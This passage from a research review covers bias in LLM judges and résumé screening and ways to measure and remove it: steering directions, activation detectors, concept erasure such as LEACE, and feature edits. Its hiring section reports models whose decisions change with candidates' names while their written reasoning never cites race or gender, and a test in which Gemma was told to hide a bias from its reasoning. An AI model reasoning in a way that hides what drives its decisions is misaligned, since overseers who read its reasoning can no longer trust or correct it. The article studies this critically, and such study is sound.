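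There is some evidence that the activations contain more than a score. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, most answers with a cue were far from those without one, whether the cue was favourable or unfavourable, and the clusters didn't match the scores. The fitted directions could still mix the score with this other information.

Xu and colleagues claim that changing the direction is enough to change the judge's scores, but say they haven't shown that the judge normally uses it to produce them. The distinction goes back to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), who showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an edit can produce the expected behaviour by activating a pathway that plays no part in the model's usual computation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found such effects in unmodified models doing natural tasks, even when the edits were no larger than ordinary differences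 between activations.

### Restoring the score

In the second half of the causal test, the researchers subtracted the direction from cued answers whose scores had fallen. They estimated the direction on four-fifths of these answers and corrected the rest, to avoid testing on the examples used for fitting. This removed 54% of the shift for missing citations, 51% for the reviewer note and 45% for unreviewed AI output.

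About half of the bias remained after this correction, though the paper describes it as restoring near-baseline scores. Every score in this group had fallen by at least two points, so the remaining gap must have been at least 0.9 points. Even a successful correction wouldn't prove that the direction had carried the bias, because adding two points to a score cancels a two-point penalty whatever caused it. The researchers didn't try deleting the direction to see whether the cue still lowered the score.

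Xu and colleagues compare steering with one fix that doesn't require access to activations, in which a language model rewrites the answer to neutralise the cue. Rewriting removed only 9% to 15% of the shift. That is surprisingly little for the reviewer note, since deleting the note would restore the plain answer and its original score. The researchers didn't test deletion because a real system wouldn't know which sentence was the cue. They also didn't test a warning in the prompt, recalibrated scores or a panel of judges, and they say they don't claim to beat such methods.

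Their results for GPT-4.1 do include four scoring prompts. Asking the judge to reason first made little difference. The average penalty for unfavourable cues went from 0.75 to 0.86 points with a lenient prompt and from 0.36 to 0.35 with a strict one. The strict prompt halved the penalty, but it also pushed all scores towards the middle of the scale, so relative to the spread of the scores, the penalty shrank by only about a third.

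The correction's effect on answers that don't need it is also unclear, because the reported results cover only answers that a cue had already harmed. An engineer who didn't know which answers those were would have to either subtract the direction from every answer, which could inflate the scores of plain answers and bad ones, or correct only the answers that a detector flags.

### Predicting which scores will drop

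Xu and colleagues built such a detector. For each answer, they measured how far the judge's activations lay along two of the classifier directions at every layer. They then fitted a linear model to these measurements to predict whether the judge would score the answer at least one point lower than the plain version. They trained the model on six benchmarks and tested it on three others.

They report its accuracy as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen degraded case a higher risk than a randomly chosen fair one:

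$$\text{AUC} = P\left(r(x_{\text{degraded}}) > r(x_{\text{fair}})\right)$$

Suppose a detector assigns risks of 0.9 and 0.4 to two degraded cases, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two fair ones. It ranks the degraded case higher in three of the four degraded-fair pairs, so its AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

On the three unseen benchmarks, the detector had an AUC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. With other choices of unseen benchmarks, its AUC was between 0.80 and 0.83. A more complex detector did better on familiar benchmarks, at 0.90, but fell to 0.75 on the unseen ones.

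A detector with an AUC of 0.82 is useful for ranking cases but would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 scores are degraded and the risks in each group follow bell curves of equal width. Catching 80 of the degraded scores would also flag about 290 fair ones.

The comparison with text is also uneven, because the text-only detector was GPT-4o-mini with no training on the task, while the activation detector was trained on labelled examples. A text classifier trained on the same examples could learn that a note about reviewers usually lowers the score more than a change of tone does. The comparison also lacks another baseline, the judge's own score, which is available as soon as the judge has finished and is presumably lower when a cue has reduced it.

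Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ran a fairer comparison on a different bias. They used probes on activations from just before a judge's first verdict to predict whether the verdict would change if the two answers swapped places. Across four small judges, the probes had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.85. A baseline trained on the judge's stated confidence, its choice, the probabilities behind that choice and the lengths of the answers had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.78. The probes beat the baseline by 0.06 to 0.11, a real gain but much smaller than the gap of about 0.2 that Xu and colleagues report. Asking the judge again with the answers swapped would show directly whether its verdict changes, but this requires a second judgement.

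### Cues that nobody has listed

The three unseen benchmarks contained new questions but the same seven cues, so the result is little evidence that the detector would work on an eighth. Before they could fit a direction, Xu and colleagues had to know each bias, write examples of it and confirm that it changed the judge's scores, which means they had already detected it from the judge's behaviour. Swapped directions partly worked, so the detector may work on related cues. Training on six cues and testing on the seventh would be an easy way to test this.

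*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) addresses an earlier step, automatically searching for biases that researchers haven't specified. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) instead trains a probe to predict whether the judge's verdicts are correct. This requires known right answers rather than a list of cues, and a warning from the probe wouldn't identify what had misled the judge.

A judge's activations can contain the information needed for a better verdict than the one it gives. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is worse. Their verdicts agreed with human labels 46% of the time, while a small probe trained on their activations agreed 85% of the time. A probe could do well on this benchmark by learning to pick the answer that looks worse. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface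 features, the probe's agreement fell to 69%, well above the 51% they got with shuffled labels.

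## Race and gender in hiring decisions

It is debatable whether a judge should ignore earlier reviewers' opinions, but an employer has no excuse for preferring a candidate because of the race or gender that a name suggests. If a model keeps making different decisions about the same résumé when only the name changes, it is biased. We can establish this without deciding who deserved an interview.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) compared prompt instructions with an edit to the model's activations. The study used four versions of each of 111 real IT résumés, with names and pronouns that suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man. A model acting as a screening agent decided whether to interview each candidate. The race gap was the difference between the interview rates for Black and White versions,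 so rates of 50% and 40% would give a gap of 10 percentage points.

Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest was an explanation, several paragraphs long, of why favouring either group is wrong. In simple tests, the race gap averaged over the four instructions was 2 points or less in all seven models.

### Adding a company and a quota

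The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by naming Meta as the employer, listing the job's locations and adding text about the company's culture from its careers page. With the same anti-bias instructions, the race gap of Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to more than 11, in favour of Black candidates. Gemma-3 12B went from under 1 point to 10, but Gemma-2 27B reached only 2.

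Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had gaps of about 7 to 9 points when they answered only "Yes" or "No". Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning first removed Gemini's gap, but GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by about 4 points. The gaps widened again when the researchers told the models that the job had over 200 applicants and that they should accept only the top 10%. They reached between 5 and 8 points for GPT-4o, Gemini and an older Claude model, and GPT-4o's gender gap reached 8 points in favour of women. The largest average gap in the study was about 12 points, and with single instructions it reached 15.

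It isn't clear why these details matter. On its careers page, Meta says it welcomes people from all backgrounds, which might have led the models to favor minority candidates. But the gaps stayed about the same size after Karvonen and Marks deleted that part of the text.

Every prompt contained an anti-bias instruction, so the study can't show how large the gaps would have been without one. The instructions may have narrowed the gaps a little, or widened them by drawing attention to race. They did not prevent the bias, though an engineer who had tested them only in the simple setting would have thought they did.

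### Which candidates the models favour

Every clear gap Karvonen and Marks found favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Field experiments with human employers show the opposite, which is a reason to check whether other researchers see the same pattern in language models.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested interview decisions by giving 14 models pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real job postings, with 24,024 Black-White pairs per model. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones, by up to 3 points. Most of the later models also favoured women, with the largest gap, 5.8 points, in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap on race or gender. The prompts contained no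 anti-bias instruction, so such instructions can't be the only cause of the reversal.

The direction of the bias can reverse with a different output or wording. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate a salary for each candidate. In every combination of model and recruiter role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male version of a résumé. Part of that gap came from descriptions that differed between the versions, such as "understanding" for women and "technical" for men. With identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the model played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when it played a senior recruiter.

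Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the wording of job advertisements. In six small open models, words like "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates, and phrases like "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates. The researchers stated each candidate's gender or race outright, so their results may not apply when only a name signals it.

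A model could invite more women to interview and still suggest paying them less. Someone who removes the gap in interview rates has to measure suggested salaries separately.

### Reasons that leave out the name

Karvonen and Marks also checked whether a reader could have caught the bias from the models' written reasoning. They searched the reasoning of three commercial models for words about race and gender, and had GPT-4o review it. They found no case where a model gave race or gender as a reason.

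In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4, which had been trained to reason before answering, interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision changed with the name and pronouns on 63 résumés, and none of its reasoning on those résumés acknowledged race or gender as a factor.

One of the 63 was an engineer with about 20 years of military IT experience. The model gave the candidate an interview under the name Tamika Williams but not under the name Todd Baker. Either reply would look reasonable alone. Both listed the same strengths and the same worries about a military background and an unpolished résumé. For Williams, the model wrote that the skills would transfer to a private company, but for Baker it wrote that the worries were serious enough to keep him out of the top tier.

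A single reversal like this could be a close decision that went differently the second time. But the overall gap shows that the names were affecting decisions, and a person monitoring the reasoning would have seen no sign of it. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a roughly similar problem in five other models, where bias in the reasoning steps was not highly correlated with bias in the answers.

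### Finding unmentioned factors without looking inside

A reader of the reasoning would miss this bias, but a black-box test doesn't have to rely on the reasoning. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing in its explanations. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Sort the inputs, such as résumés, into groups of similar ones and show a few from each group to a language model, which suggests factors that might affect the decision.
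2. Have a language model rewrite each input in two ways, one that strengthens the factor and one that removes it.
3. Run the model under test on both versions and count the pairs where its decision changes.
4. Test whether significantly more decisions change in one direction than in the other.
5. Discard the factor if the model cites it in more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

On the résumés from Karvonen and Marks, this procedure found unmentioned biases towards women in five of seven models and towards Black-sounding names in five. The effects were about 3 to 5 points, smaller than the original 6 to 12, perhaps because all the models reasoned before they answered. The procedure also found that QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points, although the job description did not ask for any language and nobody had set out to test for this bias.

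To measure how much the procedure misses, Arcuschin and colleagues told Gemma-3 27B to apply a particular bias and keep it out of its reasoning. The procedure found the bias in 34 of 40 tests, which varied the bias and its direction. It missed the other six because the model that checks for mentions wrongly concluded that the reasoning had cited the factor. But a bias written into the prompt may be easier to find than one from training, and the procedure can only test factors that its first step suggests.

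Some models do mention race in their written reasoning, so Karvonen and Marks's finding that it never came up does not hold generally. In one version of the race test, the procedure discarded the result for six of the seven models because their reasoning cited race too often. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, although Grok sometimes mentioned race only to call it irrelevant.

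### Moving race and gender to a neutral midpoint

The alternative to better instructions is to stop the model from using race and gender at all. Karvonen and Marks did this with affine concept editing, a method that Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose developed to control when models refuse requests. The method finds a direction for an attribute and moves every activation to the same neutral point along it.

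The directions came from short synthetic scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, which Tamkin and colleagues had generated with a language model for an earlier study. No real résumés went into them. For race, the steps at each layer are:

1. Run the model on scenarios with White-associated and Black-associated details, and average the activations for each group over all tokens. Call the averages $\bar{h}_+$ and $\bar{h}_-$.
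2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each entry by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so that entries which vary a lot anyway don't dominate. A tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

$$\tilde{d} = \frac{\bar{h}_+ - \bar{h}_-}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

3. Rescale the result to length 1, which gives the direction $u = \tilde{d} / \|\tilde{d}\|$.
4. Find how far each group's average lies along $u$, and take the midpoint:

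$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{h}_+^\top u + \bar{h}_-^\top u\right)$$

5. When the model reads a résumé, shift every activation $h$ along $u$ until it reaches the midpoint:

$$h' = h - \left(h^\top u - b\right) u$$

The researchers computed a second direction for gender and subtracted both shifts. They applied the edit to every token at every layer so that a later layer could not recompute the candidate's race from the name and represent it along the same direction.

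Suppose an activation has only two entries, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The White-associated average is (8, 7) and the Black-associated average is (2, 3), so the difference is (6, 4). Dividing each entry by its standard deviation gives (3, 4), and dividing that by its length, 5, gives $u$ = (0.6, 0.8). The two averages lie at 10.4 and 3.6 along $u$, and their midpoint is 7.

The model reads a new résumé and produces the activation (12, 6). Its position along $u$ is 0.6 × 12 + 0.8 × 6 = 12, which is 5 past the midpoint of 7. Subtracting 5 times $u$, or (3, 4), gives (9, 2), whose position is 7. Every other activation also ends up at 7, so this direction no longer distinguishes the candidates.

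Deleting the direction would also make the candidates equal along it, but it would set their value to 0, far from where either group normally falls. In early tests, deletion worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers. The midpoint between the groups is closer to the values the rest of the network normally receives.

The edit doesn't remove every difference between the groups. In the example, the two group averages end up at about (6.0, 4.3) and (4.0, 5.7), so a new classifier could still separate the groups along a different direction.

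### What the edit changed

The table shows the share of candidates that each model chose to interview in the test with Meta's details, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. The averages are calculated from Karvonen and Marks's results. The last column shows the change in accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | MMLU (points) |
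|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% | −3.7 |

The race gap fell below 1 point in all four models. Across all the settings tested, the average gap was typically under 1 point and never above 2.5. Mistral had the best result, because it ended up treating both groups roughly as it had previously treated White candidates and lost almost no general knowledge.

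The result for Gemma-3 12B is more worrying. Its overall interview rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0% after the edit. Karvonen and Marks say that such changes mainly reflect the correction of bias, but correcting the bias should have left the rate between the two groups' original rates of 48.3% and 58.6%. Both groups ended up well above that range, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient with everyone. Nobody knows whether the extra candidates deserved interviews, because the study has no record of which applicants were good.

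The gender gap also varied across the four instructions. With one, the edited Gemma-3 12B selected women for interviews 5.4 percentage points more often than men, and with another it selected men 3.2 points more often. These gaps largely cancel in the average, which is 0.7 points. Some of the variation may be chance, since each rate comes from 222 résumé versions and 5.4 points is only 12 interviews. Still, an employer would use one prompt, not the average of four, so their own gap could exceed the limit of 2.5 points.

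In this test, it would have been simpler and just as effective for the employer to remove names and pronouns before the model saw the résumé. The four versions would then have been identical and would have had to get the same decision. The edit has an advantage only if something else in the résumé reveals race or gender.

To test this, the researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which have mostly Black students, indicated Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory indicated White ones. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse by about 7.6 points. After the edit, they favoured those from Georgetown and Emory by about 1 and 2 points, respectively.

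The race direction came from scenarios unrelated to these colleges, and neutralising it removed most of the gap. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college and using it, rather than responding only to other differences between colleges that a recruiter might legitimately care about. The evidence would be stronger if Karvonen and Marks had compared their directions with random ones as a control.

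The results are also limited to two races, two genders and one occupation. The prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, and the study did not simulate a full hiring process with interviews and competing candidates. The edit requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could not try it on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, which had similar biases.

### A race representation that did not transfer

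An earlier study, Nguyen and Tan's *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), had much less encouraging results on whether such edits generalise. It had two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, decide on made-up applications for university places and jobs. Gemma favoured White and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones, while Llama favoured Asian and Latino applicants.

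Instead of averaging activations, they searched for a race subspace, a set of directions that together carry the applicant's race. They took pairs of applications with different names and looked for a subspace $R$ with the following property. If they copied the part of one applicant's activation that lies in $R$ into the other's, the model's decision should change just as it would if they had swapped the names:

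$$h' = P_R^{\perp}\, h_{\text{target}} + P_R\, h_{\text{source}}$$

Here $P_R$ keeps the part of an activation inside the subspace, and $P_R^{\perp}$ keeps the part outside it. At the best layer for university admissions, this edit produced the same decision as a real name swap in up to 85% of test pairs.

To remove the bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all applicants. They measured bias as the standard deviation of the decisions across four races for the same qualifications, on a scale from 0 to 50. The edit reduced Gemma's bias from 13.5 to 5.8 for admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring, with little change in how many applicants the model accepted.

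Anti-bias instructions did much worse. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its hiring score from 8.6 to 20.3. Several other instructions lowered the score to 0, but only because Gemma rejected everyone. Deleting a random subspace of the same size had the same effect. The interview rates in the previous table matter because a model with no gap between groups may have stopped distinguishing between applicants at all.

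Editing the subspace from admissions also cut the bias score in hiring by 63%. But when the researchers put the applicant's details in a bulleted list instead of a sentence, the same edit lowered Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When they stated the applicant's race outright, the edit reduced bias no more than replacing the whole activation with an average did. Llama's subspace transferred even less well.

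Partly because of this result, Karvonen and Marks took their directions from synthetic scenarios and tested them on real résumés. They could have succeeded because they used larger models, edited every layer, or changed only one direction for race. Nguyen and Tan edited a single layer and used 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so their edit was more likely to disturb something else.

They also fitted their subspace to the model's "Yes" and "No" decisions at the last token before the answer. The subspace may therefore contain some of the decision along with the attribute, as with the steering vectors for self-preference. A direction averaged over whole scenarios is less prone to this problem. Neither study ran both methods on the same model, so it is unclear which difference between the studies mattered.

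Removing a direction can increase a bias. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) removed a gender direction from Qwen models that recommended books and films. Afterward, the recommendations for men and women differed more. The paper suggests that the edit disrupted how the models produced recommendations instead of making them neutral.

### Predicting a bias before it appears

All of these edits start from a bias that somebody has already found. It would be more useful to predict from the internals of a model that behaves fairly in simple tests whether it will become biased in real use. Karvonen and Marks tried this in an appendix. They estimated how much each sparse autoencoder feature about a quarter of the way through the network contributed to the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". Models with more race and gender features among the largest contributors tended to show larger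 gaps when the prompts were realistic.

The researchers present this as a tentative lead. They had only a few models and many choices about how to run the analysis, so the pattern might be due to chance. When they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) is a larger test of whether a model can make fair decisions and still be biased internally. Gemma-3 12B decided on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. It approved 27.3% of the applications with White names and 27.1% of those with Black names, so its decisions showed no sign of bias. But the average difference between the model's internal representations of the two versions grew from almost nothing at the first layer to a large value near the last.

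Tripathy and Buckmann then added multiples of that difference to the activations for 32 applications with White-associated names that the model had approved. The strongest edits in the middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into denials. They conclude that the model has a bias that it normally suppresses.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The difference was about 1% of the size of a typical activation, and the strongest edit multiplied it by 40, a larger change than any real name would produce. The edits also turned very few denials into approvals, in any group or direction. If the model were suppressing a preference for White applicants, it should have approved some Black-named applications when the researchers shifted their activations toward those for White-named ones. The edit may have made the model more likely to refuse applications in general.

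As a control, the researchers built vectors from pairs of names associated with the same race, and these changed far fewer decisions. But these vectors were also much shorter, so the edits were probably weaker.

A bigger difficulty for prediction is that two other models with fair decisions, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, also had a growing internal difference between the races. An alarm based on this difference would go off for all three models. A useful alarm would have to distinguish models that will use the information from those that won't. A model's decisions can also depend on the setting. Gemma-3 12B, for example, had no race gap on these mortgages but a 10-point gap on résumés for Meta.

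Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders to examine four layers of Gemma-3 12B, but the features that differed most between the paired applications had no apparent connection to race. They suggest that information about race may be spread over many features, or that the autoencoders were too small to isolate it. An auditor who relied on this search would have found no race features, even though the model's activations clearly differed by race.

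## What remains after gender bias is removed

Before today's language models existed, researchers were already trying to remove gender bias from word embeddings, which represent each word as one fixed list of numbers. In one popular set, the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" gave "homemaker". In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she", and set the position of every gender-neutral word along it to zero, so that "nurse", for example, was no closer to "she" than to "he".

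In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that most of the bias remained. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender before the edit and had an algorithm sort all 1,000 into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words recovered the leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. The edit had changed how words related to "he" and "she" but not how they related to one another, so "nurse" was still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". A program that screens résumés could learn from those associations without using the deleted direction.

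### Making the group averages equal

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that if an edit gives women and men the same average activation, a linear classifier trained with any of the usual loss functions can do no better than ignore the activation and give everyone the same probability. They also proved that if the averages still differ, some linear classifier can do better. The averages matter because a linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of an activation's entries, so its average score for a group is the score it would give the group's average activation. When the average activations match, every linear classifier therefore gives women and men the same average score.

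Let $\mu$ be the average of all activations, $\Delta$ the difference between the two group averages, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. For two groups, their edit comes down to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta}\,\Delta$$

The fraction measures how far $x$ leans towards one group, and the edit moves $x$ back along $\Delta$ by that amount, so both group averages end up at $\mu$. LEACE changes the activations the least of all linear edits that achieve this. Affine concept editing, which Karvonen and Marks used on résumés, doesn't guarantee equal averages.

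Other kinds of classifier can still recover gender when the averages are equal. Suppose an activation is a single number, which is −1 or +1 for women and −3 or +3 for men. Both groups average zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove, and a linear classifier trained in the usual way would give everyone a 50% chance of being a man. But the distance from zero separates the groups perfectly, because it is always 1 for women and 3 for men. Even a cut-off at +2 would classify three of the four values correctly. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the losses used in training, not the accuracy of every possible cut-off.

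### Men and women in the same occupation

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies labelled by gender and profession. They edited the final activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, and used a linear classifier to predict each person's profession. To measure bias, they compared how often the classifier correctly identified the women and the men in each profession, then combined the gaps across professions.

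The edit reduced the combined gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But the gap rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the edited activations. Refitting undid about two-thirds of the improvement, even though linear classifiers still couldn't detect gender in those activations.

The theorem permits this because it says nothing about men and women within the same profession. Suppose a model represents nurses as 1 and surgeons as 0, whatever their gender, and 80 of 100 women are nurses but only 20 of 100 men. The women's average is 0.8 and the men's is 0.2, so a linear probe can guess gender from profession. If the model also has a separate number for gender, an edit can combine the two numbers to make the averages equal:

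| Group | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 80 female nurses | 1 | 0.7 |
| 20 male nurses | 1 | 1.3 |
| 20 female surgeons | 0 | −0.3 |
| 80 male surgeons | 0 | 0.3 |

Men and women now both average 0.5, and a cut-off at 0.5 still separates nurses from surgeons. But men and women in the same profession, who used to have identical values, now differ by 0.6.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that linear edits face this conflict whenever the attribute and the task are associated. No such edit can make the groups' averages equal both overall and within each profession while keeping a linear signal for profession. They tested the theory on 85 pairs of attributes from photographs of faces. After LEACE, all four image models they tried still leaked the sensitive attribute among images with the same task label.

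Their alternative makes the averages equal within each task group. This seems closer to what fairness requires, since a nurse's gender shouldn't affect whether a classifier recognises her as a nurse. A probe could still guess gender from profession, so an auditor who only checked whether gender was readable would wrongly fail this edit. He and colleagues also warn against testing a linear probe on the data used to fit the edit. LEACE guarantees chance accuracy on that data, so the result is no evidence about new data.

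### The cost of a more thorough removal

Methods that target nonlinear classifiers remove more gender information, but they often damage other information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) also used the biographies. At one setting, a classifier could predict gender with 56.8% accuracy and profession with 68.5%. A stronger setting lowered gender accuracy by 2.8 points, to 54.0%, but also lowered profession accuracy by 14.3 points, to 54.2%.

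*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes a method that removes gender while losing considerably less other information. It trains one network to convert an activation into a version without gender, and a second to rebuild the original from that version plus the gender label. If the second network succeeds, the first cannot have removed anything except gender. With BERT, accuracy at predicting gender fell to about 56%, roughly chance on this test, while accuracy at predicting profession was about 74%. The best earlier method reached only 56% to 61% on profession at the same gender accuracy.

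Simai and colleagues prove that their method removes gender completely under ideal conditions, including that gender is independent of everything worth keeping. The biographies don't meet that condition, because some professions have many more women than others. If profession reveals gender, no method can hide gender perfectly and preserve profession perfectly. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every nonlinear classifier without causing damage is infeasible unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

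All of these tests involve training new classifiers on edited activations, so they don't show what a language model would do if it continued computing from them. Belrose and colleagues did run language models with edited activations, but they removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, instead of gender. Erasing this information at every layer raised the prediction error of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24. A researcher who used only that method would have mistaken some of the damage it caused for evidence that the model relied on parts of speech.

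### Connections that change with training

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) looked for the parts of language models that produce biased text. They used two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-2, all old models. To measure gender bias, they gave the models sentences to continue, such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded", and added up the probabilities of male words among the ten most likely next words. For nationality bias, they used sentences such as "Afghan people are so" and added up the probabilities of positive words.

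They then ranked each connection between the models' components by how much the total would change if that connection carried activations from a neutral sentence instead, such as one with "broadcaster" in place of "doctor".

Chandna and colleagues conclude that the biases are localised. The important connections did cluster in certain layers, but reducing the total bias score by 90% required disabling about 40% of the top connections in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large. The score would also fall if disabling those connections just made the models worse at predicting sensible words, so this is weak evidence for a distinct bias mechanism.

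The researchers also replaced the activations on a fixed number of top connections and tested two unrelated abilities: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and finding the names of people, places and organisations. The table shows the results for the sentence about the doctor's mistake.

| Model | Gender bias | Grammar score | Name-finding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −21.9% | −0.7% | −2.7% |
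| GPT-2 Large | −2.9% | −6.4% | −0.2% |
| Llama-2 | −28.8% | −5.7% | −6.3% |

Most of the gender bias remained in every model. GPT-2 Large's grammar score fell by a larger percentage than its bias did. The edit reduced GPT-2 Small's nationality bias by 35.9% but lowered both of its other scores by more than 20%.

Chandna and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the test sentences. They say this leaves the bias unchanged, but the connections that ranked highest for nationality bias changed noticeably. An engineer who had disabled the original connections might therefore have missed the new ones. Some of the change could be noise in the ranking, because adding "As expected," to the start of the nationality sentences also produced a mostly different set of top-ranked connections. Ranking the connections again in an unchanged model, with new sentences of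 the same form, would show how much the ranking varies without fine-tuning.

Later training can also strengthen a bias. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social biases in BERT models. In the LEACE experiment, retraining only the final classifier brought back most of the gap. Anyone who removes a bias therefore has to test for it again after every later round of training. The test should include a newly fitted probe, since the bias may now be represented somewhere the old probe doesn't measure.

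### Recognising names without stereotyping jobs

Removing all gender information from a model isn't always desirable, since a translator may need to know that Maria is usually a woman's name. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether an edit could preserve this knowledge while reducing stereotypes about jobs. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or eight occupations and asked it to label each item "Male" or "Female". They checked the name labels against correct answers and measured how far the occupation labels were from an even split.

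Researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the model's activations into features, and set 100 features per layer to zero. The most successful edit for gender removed the features that contributed most to the model's labels for names. The model's accuracy on names rose from 87.3% to 88.0%, and its bias on occupations fell by 6.1%.

Shan and Mueller take this as evidence that stereotyping and recognition use independent mechanisms. But about 94% of the measured bias remained. Most of the 41 occupations didn't change at all, and three (cook, CEO and supervisor) account for nearly all of the improvement.

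A test with ordinary sentences went much better. The Winogender benchmark has 720 sentences that test whether a model can identify whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun goes against the occupation's majority gender. After Shan and Mueller removed features selected from the occupation lists, accuracy on those 240 rose from 69.6% to 79.6%. Accuracy on the other 480 works out to about 83% before and 82% after. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank from about 13 points to 3, as it should after a specific fix.

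However, three other ways of choosing the features worked almost as well, with accuracies of 78.3% to 78.9% on the 240 sentences. Two of them had slightly increased the bias on the occupation lists. Removing a random set of features would show whether the choice of features matters here.

Edits for other attributes had less predictable effects. Removing the features that mattered most for labelling names by race reduced racial bias on occupations by 34.2% and lowered name accuracy by about 2 points. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the label written before each word instead of after it, every edit for race made racial bias worse. For education, removing the features that contributed most to the model's output increased the bias by 75.5%, because the model began to output "Bachelor" for jobs such as counsellor, where its output had mostly been "Master".

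Other methods have similar side effects. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) compared anti-bias prompts, edits to the weights and two ways of deleting a bias direction, across ten models. It measured stereotypes about gender, race, religion and profession, regardless of which one the fix targeted. Reducing one bias frequently increased another or made the model less coherent. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) also found that BiasEdit, the weight-editing method in that comparison, substantially reduced bias but made every model tested worse at language modelling.

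### Associations that don't reach the answer

A model may also associate gender with ability without giving men and women different answers. Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for this in three small open models in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*. They computed a direction for how expert the user seems by taking the average difference in activations between sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and ones such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic".

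The models then answered 2,000 work-related questions, each followed by a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." For each prompt, the researchers measured how far the activations lay along the expertise direction and how advanced the answer's language was. Adding the direction made answers more complex.

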